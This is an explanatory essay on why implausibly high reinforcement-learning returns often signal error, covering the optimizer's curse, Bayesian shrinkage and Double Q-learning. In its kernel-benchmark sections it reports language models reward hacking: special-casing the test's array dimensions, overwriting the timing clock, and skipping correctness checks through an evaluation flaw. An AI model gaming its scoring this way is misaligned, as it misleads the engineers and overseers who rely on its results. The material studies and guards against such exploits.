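# Treating Implausibly High Returns as Evidence of Error in Learned Agents

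## What counts as an implausibly high return, and what can cause it

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a score for the action, and adjusts to score higher next time. A higher score usually means better work, but occasionally a score is far above anything the designers expected, and they have to decide whether it reflects a discovery or a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes from AI researchers, including brilliant game play and blatant exploitation of scoring loopholes, and traces both to the same optimization process.

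### An agent paid for speed

Some of the clearest examples come from speeding up GPU kernels. A GPU is the graphics chip on which most AI models run, and a kernel is a small program that carries out a calculation on it. Suppose an AI system receives a slow but correct kernel and has three rounds to write a faster one. After each round, a test harness runs both kernels on the same inputs. The reward is the speedup if the new kernel's output is correct, and 0 if it is wrong. For example, a correct kernel that takes a third of the time gets a reward of 3.

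The AI system is the agent. Its policy is the rule by which it picks its next move; Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define this as a mapping from everything the agent has done and observed so far to a probability distribution over its next action. Each payout is a reward. The return is the total over the run, usually with later rewards counted for less, by a discount factor γ for each round of delay:

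G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0, 2 and 3, the return is 0 + 1.8 + 2.43 = 4.23. A value estimate is the agent's forecast of the return from some point onward. After the failed first round, a perfect forecast would have been 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. A Q-value is a value estimate for a particular action, such as merging two steps of the calculation into one. Returns and value estimates can go wrong in different ways because a return is calculated from rewards the agent has already received, while a value estimate is a prediction.

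The designers want a kernel that computes the right result and saves time in a real product. That is the true reward, but the agent receives only the observed reward, which is whatever score the harness assigns. The two can differ even when the agent doesn't cheat. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) cites a benchmark that put agent-written kernels inside the production modules they were meant to improve, where speedups of several times shrank to at most 1.25×.

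### Five explanations

An agent can earn an implausibly high return because it has found a much better solution. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks. One task was GELU, a function that neural networks apply to each number in a large array. PyTorch, the standard software library, computed it in seven separate steps, reading the array from memory and writing it back at every step. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that achieved a real 8.5-fold speedup by reading the array once, doing all seven steps, and then writing the result.

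Luck can also produce an implausibly high return. Every timing has some error, so if the agent writes many kernels and keeps the one with the fastest measured time, that kernel will tend to be one whose error made it look faster than it is. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and it happens even when each timing is correct on average. Short tasks make it worse. According to the Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, the notes to a revised edition of the benchmark, dozens of the original tasks finished within microseconds, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could far exceed the time needed to run it.

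A value estimate can also be high because there are no data on what it describes. Suppose an agent learned from a fixed log of old kernels, all for small matrices, and now has to rate a rewrite for enormous ones. Its critic, the network that estimates values, might output 40 without any measurement to support it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies this as reward hacking, in which the agent chooses an action the recorded data do not support because the critic extrapolates badly. The label is a little misleading, since the error is in the value estimate rather than the reward.

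Such errors can compound. Most value learning updates the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next, which is called bootstrapping. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with an older example that has two states and no rewards, so the correct value of both states is zero. The estimates share a single weight and are w for the first state and 2w for the second. If w starts at 1, γ = 0.9, and only the first state is updated, its target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the update increases w. That also increases the second state's estimate, which raises the next target. With repeated updates, both estimates grow without limit.

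The effect is milder in practice. The same researchers trained agents on 57 Atari games with every reward clipped to at most 1 and γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Estimates passed that limit in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning, the simplest of the four update rules they compared. Across the experiments, estimates often exceeded a million before coming back down. An impossibly high estimate can therefore occur in ordinary training, even when the agent has neither performed exceptionally well nor cheated.

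Then there is reward misspecification, where the reward rule works exactly as written and pays for the wrong thing. The largest speedup that Zhang and colleagues saw anywhere in the benchmark was 374×, on a task called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The harness drew all its test inputs from between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5's kernel checked whether the input had the exact dimensions of the test array and, if so, handed it back untouched. On positive numbers that is the correct answer. On three other tasks the operations happen to cancel, so that the right output is zero for every input, and a kernel that returns zeros without calculating anything can post 30× to 200×. (A well-known boat-racing agent belongs here too: it circled a lagoon collecting points and never finished the course.)

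Misspecification can inflate a return without making it look implausible. KernelBench timed its PyTorch baseline without TF32, a setting that sends matrix multiplications to faster circuits on the chip and takes one line of code to switch on. GPT-5.5's average speedup was 1.43×, too modest to raise suspicion. With TF32 on and stricter tests of correctness, it fell to 0.88×, which is slower than the baseline.

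The remaining explanation is reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) reserves the term for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and excludes merely gaming a reward rule. NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example, in which an optimizing agent worked on 235 kernel tasks. In 134 submissions (3.3% of the total), the code overwrote critical functions such as the one that reads the clock, so the harness recorded a short time whatever the kernel did.

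Misspecification and tampering are not sharply distinct. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes reported speedups above 1000× from kernels that computed the answer once and returned the stored copy on every timed repetition. This counts as misspecification because the clock was accurate and the correctness check was intact, but the distinction might not matter to an engineer misled by the result.

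A second look can tell the five apart, provided it differs from the first look in the right respect.

| Cause | Time the same kernel again | Try new inputs | Use a clock the agent cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Luck picked out by a maximum | Falls back toward the average | Falls back | Falls back |
| Extrapolation | No timing exists yet; the first one usually disappoints | Disappoints | Disappoints |
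| Misspecification | Holds | Collapses if the inputs expose the flaw | Holds |
| Tampering | Holds | Holds | Collapses |

Repeating the test does not expose a flawed rule or a tampered clock. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the inputs by tripling them, shrinking them a hundredfold and flipping their signs. The GELU kernel passed every test, but the ReLU shortcut failed as soon as negative numbers appeared. These changes would not have exposed the always-zero tasks, because zero is the correct answer to them, so the researchers had to find that flaw in the tasks' algebra.

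### How much a high score proves

Second looks cost time and money, so it helps to know how suspicious to be beforehand. Call a run an exploit if its score comes from misspecification or tampering, and genuine otherwise. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is then:

odds of an exploit given the score = prior odds of an exploit × (chance that an exploit reaches the score ÷ chance that a genuine run reaches it)

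Suppose that 1% of runs contain an exploit, so the prior odds are 1 to 99, and that half of the runs with an exploit reach a given score. If only 0.1% of genuine runs reach that score, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500. The odds become 500 to 99, so a run with that score has about an 83% chance of containing an exploit. If 20% of genuine runs reach it instead, the ratio drops to 2.5, the odds to 2.5 to 99, and the probability to about 2.5%. Exploits are equally common in both cases and reach the score equally often. A high return is stronger evidence of error in the first case because genuine runs rarely achieve it.

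In the KernelBench tests, the seven models beat PyTorch on 40 to 53% of tasks, so running faster than PyTorch was not unusual. Zhang and colleagues had two language models audit the 453 kernels that beat PyTorch and passed the stricter tests, and confirmed 4 hacks, fewer than 1%. The count may be somewhat low, because people reviewed a kernel by hand only if both auditors had flagged it.

The 1% prior is invented, and measured rates vary widely. Lin and colleagues rejected 14.5% of their agent's submissions as reward hacking, though the largest group had only done the arithmetic at lower precision than the task required. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, counted tasks that could be hacked rather than actual exploits, and found that leading models could hack 323 of 1,968 agent tasks, or 16%. The rate also depends on training.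 *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a sibling model that had gone through reinforcement learning. Replacing the 1% prior with those rates in the second calculation changes the 2.5% result to 1.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 29% for R1-Zero. The survey warns against pooling such rates across tasks, which seems right because a prior taken from one harness may be badly wrong for another.

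Some scores are so high that no genuine run should reach them. The Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates such a limit for multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices on an Nvidia H100 chip. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so a kernel that performs them all needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel finishes sooner, the lab writes, "something is wrong", though the error could be in the limit itself. Lin and colleagues compute such limits automatically from the shapes of the arrays, ignoring their contents, so a kernel that makes legitimate use of repeated data might beat the limit. They therefore treat a time below the limit as an "audit signal" and inspect both the kernel and the limit.

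The main difficulty is that nobody knows how likely a new kind of agent is to reach a given score genuinely. Dharna and colleagues describe two cases in which people doubted genuine results. When the poker program Libratus was beating top professionals in 2017, people told its co-creator Noam Brown that they did not believe such a margin was possible. They were judging by a 2015 match that an earlier program had lost. In 2016, Go players who saw AlphaGo's Move 37, a strange move that helped it win its second game against Lee Sedol, thought the human operator might have made a mistake. In both cases, the doubters could roughly estimate how often humans achieve such results but not how often these programs would.

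### Who does the doubting

Microsoft's search engine Bing has an automated alarm that goes off when an experiment earns too much money. Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their book on online experiments, that the cause is usually a serious bug, such as billing twice. In 2012 a new layout for ad headlines set off the alarm, but the 12% rise in revenue was real and held up in repeated trials. The staff had still been right to suspect a bug, because Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year and sees a gain that large from a simple change only once every few years.

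Designers can also fail to question an implausibly high result. In February 2025 the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported on a system from the Japanese startup Sakana AI that had supposedly made kernels 10 to 100 times faster. A Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that the system was using a memory flaw in the evaluation code to skip the correctness check. Sakana admitted this and apologized in a statement now at the top of the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

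People cannot read every result in a training run, so developers build checks for suspicious results into the algorithm. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) identified six kinds of hack, including kernels that the program defines but never calls, and screened for them with automatic code analysis and a second language model as judge. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a smaller model for the same job, used strict rule-based checks. The agent itself need not doubt its results, because outputs flagged as suspicious stop earning reward.

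The third possibility is learned skepticism, where the trained model itself questions a reward. To do this, a model would need to know a good deal about how its trainers score it, and it could also use that knowledge to exploit the scoring. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a model able to reason about flaws in its feedback could behave well most of the time and exploit the flaws where it predicts that nobody will notice. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel used the shortcut only on arrays with the test's dimensions, and contained a working ReLU routine for every other size. Zhang and colleagues call that deliberate. Whether or not that is the right word, a model that can write a check for the test's dimensions has much of the information it would need to warn its designers about the test.

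Researchers have developed five broad responses to a value that looks too good. The first is to shrink every estimate toward a prior expectation, shrinking the noisiest estimates most. The second is to correct the estimator, rather than its result, so that taking a maximum no longer biases values upward. The third, pessimism, is to act on the lowest value that is still plausible given the data. The fourth, decoupled feedback, is to get information about a state's reward from outside that state, since the same corruption may not affect it. The fifth, quantilization, is to pick at random among the options that score well instead of choosing the top one.

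## Discounting every estimate toward a prior

The idea of shrinking estimates toward a prior expectation comes from decision analysis, a branch of management science in which analysts estimate the value of each of a firm's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) argue that a firm following this advice should expect disappointment, even if its analysts aren't biased toward optimism. Their opening example, which Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is an executive whose analysts recommend an innovative investment. Smith and Winkler think she is right to feel a bit skeptical, even though the analysis seems fair.

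An option's true value here means the figure an analysis would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. Finding it might cost millions, while a real study might cost $50,000, so a firm has to work with an estimate. Post-decision surprise, an idea from Harrison and March (1984), is what the chosen option turns out to be worth minus what the analysts estimated beforehand, and a negative surprise is called a disappointment.

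### Why the chosen option disappoints

Let μᵢ be the true value of option i and Vᵢ its estimate. Suppose every estimate is unbiased, so that Vᵢ equals μᵢ when averaged over its possible errors. Call the option with the highest estimate k, and the option that is truly best m. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves the result with two inequalities:

Vₖ − μₖ ≥ Vₖ − μₘ ≥ Vₘ − μₘ

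The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than m, and the right one because no estimate is higher than Vₖ. Averaged over the possible errors, the last term is zero, because m is the same option whatever the errors are and its estimate is unbiased. The first term is the disappointment, so its average must be zero or more, and it is positive if there is any chance of picking an option worse than m.

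In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment because the chosen option is worth nothing. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. A textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes gives around 2 for thirty. These figures are proportional to the standard deviation of the error, so if an agent times ten equally fast kernels once each, and the timings have a standard deviation of 5%, the kernel that appears fastest will look about 8% faster than it is, on average.

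Equal options are the worst case, because even a perfect analysis could not separate them. Smith and Winkler also tried three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but the figures they published for this case were wrong. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed the mistake, and Smith and Winkler attributed it to an error in their simulation in a correction published in 2007.

| Separation Δ | Disappointment as published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
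|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of 1.0, the winning estimate averages about 1.22. The chosen option is worth only about 0.68 on average, because a worse option wins 27% of the time, so the estimate is too high by an average of 0.54. Subtracting the best option's value of 1 instead gives 0.22, which may be how the mistake arose. The correction makes the curse much harder to dismiss, since it persists among options whose true values differ. Ben-Haim's notes, dated December 2019, reproduce the original page with the old numbers.

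Correlation between the errors weakens the effect. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, they don't affect which option is chosen, so the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and the average disappointment is zero.

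### Optimism and bad choices

An inflated estimate does not always lead to a bad choice. In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) considers a decision tree in which chance first determines a person's situation, and the person then chooses between two options. Choosing the option with the higher estimate in each situation may be sensible. The problem arises when someone averages the estimates for the chosen options to value the whole tree. Gelman writes that the curse "is not that the optimizer is making bad decisions" but that the resulting total is too optimistic.

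Averaging over more situations does not reduce the error. If the two options are always equal and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, each winning estimate is 0.56 too high on average, and so is the average over a thousand situations. Q-learning combines maximizing and averaging in much the same way at every update. Working independently of Smith and Winkler, Gelman had studied the problem in a 2007 paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu. They proposed correcting it with either the parametric bootstrap, which simulates fresh data from the fitted model to estimate how far the procedure overshoots, or hierarchical Bayes, which Smith and Winkler also use.

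Gelman's point holds if the estimates are equally noisy and there is no other reason to prefer one option. But when some estimates are noisier than others, the highest tends to be one of the noisier ones, so the choice itself can be wrong. Smith and Winkler's "disciplined skepticism" deals with both problems by combining each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for what options of this kind are worth before anyone has analyzed them.

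### The shrinkage formula

Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and variance τ², and an estimate V equals the true value μ plus normal noise with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of μ once V is known is proportional to the prior density times the density of the estimate:

exp[−(μ − μ₀)²/2τ²] × exp[−(V − μ)²/2σ²]

Multiplying out the squares in the exponent gives −½(1/τ² + 1/σ²)μ² + (μ₀/τ² + V/σ²)μ, plus terms without μ. That is the exponent of another normal distribution, and its peak, which is also its mean, lies where the derivative is zero:

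posterior mean = (μ₀/τ² + V/σ²) ÷ (1/τ² + 1/σ²) = αV + (1 − α)μ₀, where α = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The posterior mean is therefore a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean. The weight α on the estimate is close to 1 when the noise is small compared with the real differences between options, and close to 0 when the noise is much larger.

Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 with noise variance 4, so α = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and the estimate shrinks to 0.6. Option B has an estimate of 2 with noise variance 0.25, so α = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and the estimate shrinks to 1.6. Ranking the options by posterior mean instead of raw estimate therefore changes the choice from A to B.

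Such reversals occur only when the noise or the priors differ between options. If every option has the same prior and noise variance, α is also the same for all of them, and shrinkage lowers the high estimates without changing their order. An estimate twice as far above the prior mean then has twice the expected error, but the option with the higher estimate is still the better bet. Heavy-tailed errors can change this.

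### Why the disappointment goes away

Let Mᵢ be the posterior mean of option i, and suppose an agent chooses the option k with the highest posterior mean. The estimates determine both k and Mₖ. Given those estimates, the average true value of option k is Mₖ, by the definition of a posterior mean. The expected surprise is therefore zero for every possible set of estimates, and so zero overall.

Picking the highest posterior mean doesn't lead to overestimation on average, because a posterior mean is right on average for a given set of estimates, and the choice is based on those estimates. A raw estimate is right on average for a given true value, which the person choosing doesn't know, so this guarantee no longer holds once the estimate is picked for being the highest. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's paper, shows that picking the highest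 posterior mean also yields at least as much true value on average as picking the highest raw estimate.

With a very wide prior, α is nearly 1 and the posterior means are almost identical to the raw estimates. The post also raises the puzzle of why the raw estimates should then lead to disappointment when the posterior means do not. The proof averages over true values drawn from the prior. If the true values were that spread out, noise would seldom change which option ranked first. If they are closer together than the prior implies, the guarantee fails.

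Smith and Winkler's example of three worthless options shows how much disappointment remains when the prior is wrong. With a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, α is ½, so the winning option's posterior mean averages 0.42, compared with 0.85 for its unshrunken estimate. If the prior is right, other decisions balance this one because the chosen option beats its shrunken estimate. But the prior is wrong if every decision is like this one, and the agent is then still disappointed by 0.42 on average, half as much as without shrinkage.

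### Learning the prior from the options

A hierarchical model treats the prior mean as unknown too, and updates it using the whole batch of estimates. Each estimate then shrinks toward a weighted average of the mean the analyst initially expected and the batch mean. If ω² is the variance of the analyst's uncertainty about the prior mean, the weight on the batch mean for n equally noisy estimates is nω²/(nω² + τ² + σ²). With ten options and all three variances equal to 1, this weight is 10/12, or about 83%.

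We can also estimate τ², the variance of the options' true values, from the batch. If errors are independent of true values, the estimates have variance τ² + σ², so subtracting the noise variance σ² from their observed variance gives an estimate of τ².

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post made up a good test case. There are ten boxes of gold coins, and the number on each box is its true count plus the difference between two dice rolls. The dice for one box have a single side, so its label of 50 is exact. The dice for the other nine have 20 sides, and the labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. A person who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 but gets only 45 coins, because all nine of these boxes hold 45.

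The hierarchical method can estimate most of this from the labels. The nine noisy ones have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The difference between two 20-sided dice has a variance of 66.5, which leaves 5 for real differences between the boxes, so α is 5/71.5, or 0.07. The label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, and the method picks the box marked 50. But nine labels are far too few to tell a real variance of 5 from one of 10, and with an estimate of 10, the 60 would have shrunk to just over 50 and the method would have picked the wrong box.

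Companies that run many online experiments have much more to learn from. They often deploy whichever version tested best, and *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes how this favors versions that were partly lucky. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a hierarchical correction at Meta and in simulations. The correction reduced the bias more than existing methods, even when the data departed substantially from the model's assumptions.

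Standard shrinkage assumes that the amount of noise in an option's estimate is unrelated to the option's true value. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) gives a counterexample from research on which American neighborhoods help children from poor families move up. Neighborhoods with noisier estimates also tended to have higher true mobility, so shrinking all the estimates toward one overall mean pulled the noisy ones too low. For a few measures, choosing neighborhoods by the shrunken estimates gave worse results than choosing by the raw ones. A learning agent could likewise undervalue a better strategy it has just found, because the strategy has had few trials but may be the best one available. Letting the prior mean vary with the noise corrects this problem, but it requires enough data to learn how the two are related.

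### When nobody knows the prior

The most serious objection is that the correction is only as good as the prior, which is often a guess. Much of the debate took place among people who compare charities. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for shrinkage in its post *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) and acknowledged this weakness. One of his examples is BeerAdvocate, a site that ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews scored only 3.97, while one with a hundred scored 4.88. The site gave no justification for the number ten. Karnofsky recalled that it had once used a higher number, and that lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones when the site lowered it.

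A beer-rating site can use the average rating of all its beers as the prior, but the right prior for a charity is less clear. For a charity that treats intestinal worms, Karnofsky could not say whether the prior should come from other deworming charities, from health charities or from charities in general. A commenter, David Barry, showed how much the prior's spread matters too. He supposed that a published estimate of $100 per life saved came from the best 5% of programs and that cost-effectiveness was log-normally distributed. A typical program would then save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of programs span a factor of ten in cost-effectiveness, and for about $4,500 if they span a factor of 10,000.

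The shape of the prior can matter even more. Karnofsky considered a claim whose error is as large as the claim itself. With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, a claim of size X with noise variance X² shrinks to X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so larger claims deserve less weight. This result depends on the normal prior and on the noise growing with the claim. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments that estimates need adjusting toward a prior, but said that a normal or log-normal prior is wrong for such extreme cases.

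Chris Smith, a former GiveWell analyst, goes further in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). Smith grants that Bayesian correction may be excellent for an organization with many past estimates and precise measurements of how things turned out. Most charitable causes have no such record. Smith writes that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution" and thinks that inventing a prior to fill the gap makes a hunch look like a calculation. Karnofsky had proposed relying on gut feeling because formal adjustments can rarely be made well. Smith finds this odd, since anyone who can describe their prior can do the calculation, and suspects that the gut feeling is not a prior. Smith would rather test models where feedback comes quickly and favor options that look good under several models.

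Karnofsky's post has a partial answer, which is that taking a rough estimate literally amounts to using an infinitely wide prior. That is usually harder to defend than a vague prior, because people nearly always know something about what to expect. Smith can reply that nobody is obliged to decide by calculating expected values. That reply is fair for a person choosing a charity, but less so for the designers of an algorithm that picks actions by comparing numbers. If they leave out the prior, the algorithm will behave as if every value were equally likely. The designers can also often collect the record Smith asks for, by letting an agent choose a thousand kernels and timing the winners again. Smith's objection still mostly holds when the agent is doing something new, which is often when a return looks implausible.

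As a compromise, GiveWell's staff use their judgment to adjust the inputs of a model. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) explains that they find it easier to say what effect on income is plausible than what final cost-effectiveness is. For example, one trial found that deworming children raised their adult incomes by 10% a year. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, because nobody has replicated it and the effects on things like years of schooling were much smaller. Noah Haber, an entrant in GiveWell's criticism contest, proposed ranking programs by a low percentile of their estimated value instead. GiveWell declined because it thought this would penalize the same uncertainty twice. It also admits that it does not know whether its adjustments bring its estimates closer to the truth, since it rarely observes the true values.

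The deworming discount covers doubts well beyond sampling error, and a discount on an agent's rewards needs to do the same. The ReLU kernel from KernelBench posted a 374-fold speedup by returning its input untouched. Speedups are ratios, so it is natural to shrink them on a log scale. If log speedups have a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and repeated timings of the kernel vary by only 0.01, then α is 0.9996 and the 374× shrinks only to 373×. Timing the kernel more often would make the discount even smaller. The formula can discount this score heavily only if σ² includes the chance that the test is measuring the wrong thing.

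## Correcting the estimator instead of doubting the result

Shrinkage needs a prior, and the designers of a learning agent often lack a good one. Many reinforcement learning researchers instead treat inflated values as a statistical error caused by the step where the algorithm takes a maximum, and they change that step. The correction applies to every update, so nobody has to decide which values are implausibly high.

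### How a maximum inflates values

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. When the agent takes that action, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves toward the target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

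The target is meant to include the value of the best action in s′, but the maximum of several noisy estimates is too high on average. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The maximum is a convex function, so:

E[max Q(s′, a′)] ≥ max E[Q(s′, a′)]

The left side is 0.5 higher than the right for the previous section's two equally good options, if each estimate is independently off by 1.

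Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large this bias can get. If n actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are uniform between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. For five actions and ε = 0.1, that is 0.067. The bias is smaller when one action is clearly best, which is often the case in board games because few moves are good.

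Bootstrapping then passes the bias to earlier states. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before that, with γ = 0.95. The last move is worth 1, so the move before it is worth 0.95. But the estimate for that earlier move averages 0.95 × (1 + 0.067) = 1.013, so it looks better than the last move. If every state adds the same bias, the estimate ten moves before the last is 1.11, while the true value is 0.60.

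Thrun and Schwartz saw such failures when they trained a simulated robot to steer around an obstacle. Their best learning method failed completely at γ = 0.98. With one kind of neural network, the learned values were often 10 or more above their targets, even though no return could exceed 1.

### A noisy branch worth less than stopping

In a small textbook problem, the agent can go right, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or left, which leads to a second state. Every action in that state ends the episode with a random reward with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. The expected reward for going left is therefore −0.1, slightly less than for going right.

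Suppose the second state has eight actions and the agent has tried each once. The highest of the eight rewards averages about 1.32, so going left looks much better than stopping. More experience corrects this only slowly. After 100 tries of each action, the highest average reward is still about 0.04, and it falls to 0 only after about 200 tries of each.

In simulations of this problem, the agent explored at random 10% of the time, so even a perfect learner would have gone left 5% of the time. Q-learning went left much more often than right at first, and in the long run it still went left about 5% more often than optimal.

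### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

The bias arises because the same estimates choose the action and supply its value. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt separates these two jobs by keeping two tables of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂. After each move, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks one of the tables at random to update. Suppose this is Q₁.
2. It finds the action a* that has the highest value in Q₁ for the new state s′.
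3. It looks up the value of that action in Q₂.
4. It moves Q₁(s, a) toward r + γQ₂(s′, a*).

If it picks Q₂ in the first step, the tables swap roles. The agent can use the average of both tables to choose its moves.

In the textbook problem, suppose each table holds one reward for each of the eight noisy actions. The highest entry in Q₁ averages 1.32, but the entry for the same action in Q₂ averages −0.1, because the luck that raised the first entry does not affect the second. Double Q-learning applies this principle at every update, and an engineer relies on it when timing the winning kernel again.

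Van Hasselt compared Q-learning and Double Q-learning on roulette. The player has 170 possible $1 bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, and can also walk away for $0. After 100,000 trials, each updating every action, Q-learning valued all the bets at between $22.63 and $22.67, so an agent acting on these values would never walk away. The values were so high partly because γ was 0.95, which lets a bias that recurs in every update grow to γ/(1 − γ) = 19 times its size. Lowering the learning rate more gradually reduced the values to about $9.60. Double Q-learning converged much faster and did not underestimate the bets significantly.

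The other test was a small grid on which each move gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random until the agent reached the goal. Double Q-learning received much higher rewards than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was hardly any closer than Q-learning's to the true value of 0.36. An agent can choose well with inaccurate values if it ranks the actions correctly.

### The opposite bias

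Double Q-learning tends to underestimate. With the previous section's three options, worth −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate averages 0.22 above the best option's value, which is the value Q-learning needs. The double estimate is a separate estimate of the option with the highest first estimate. It is correct on average for that option, but because a worse option is sometimes chosen, it averages 0.32 below the best option's value, a larger error than the single estimate's. Van Hasselt proves that the double estimate is never too high on average, and is too low whenever a worse option might be chosen.

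Splitting the experience between two tables can also slow learning. Weng, He and colleagues (2020), in *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning*, found that doubling the learning rate removes the early slowdown, but that each table is then at least as inaccurate in the long run as ordinary Q-learning. Averaging the two tables makes the long-run mean squared error equal to that of Q-learning. The proof assumes that both algorithms converge and that only one policy is optimal.

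### From tables to neural networks

Tables are practical only for small problems. DQN, an algorithm that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels, uses a deep neural network instead. It calculates the targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network, which it refreshes every 10,000 steps.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that DQN overestimated its returns in all 49 games tested. The games were deterministic, so random rewards could not be the cause. The paper proves that estimation errors from any source are enough to cause overestimation, even if they cancel out across the actions. For example, if five actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values add up to zero with a mean square of 1, the highest estimate must be at least √(1/4) = 0.5 too high.

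Double DQN uses the current network to choose the action and the target network to evaluate it. With the other settings unchanged, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its value estimates rose sharply, while Double DQN learned much more steadily.

The correction did not help in every game. DQN played Pong optimally despite overestimating slightly, and Double DQN scored 21% on Centipede, compared with 63% for DQN. If all values were too high by the same amount, the ranking of actions would not change, so overestimation is harmful only when it is uneven.

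Robots need a different method because their actions, such as the force on each joint, vary continuously, and an algorithm cannot check every one to find the maximum. Actor-critic methods train one network, the actor, to choose actions that another network, the critic, rates highly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that training the actor in this way also produces overestimation. Double DQN's correction did little here, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks are nearly the same. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their values for the actor's next action a′:

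target = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" tested TD3 on simulated robots, with and without taking the minimum of its two value estimates. Removing the minimum cut the average return from 4,185 to 850 on Ant, a four-legged robot, but raised it slightly on HalfCheetah, a running robot, from 9,533 to 9,793.

Taking the lower value can make the estimates too low. *ADDQ* (2025) notes that actor-critic versions of double Q-learning sometimes underestimate. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this far preferable to overestimation, because the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so their errors don't spread. But an agent that avoids an action gathers little evidence that could correct a low estimate.

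### When each bias helps

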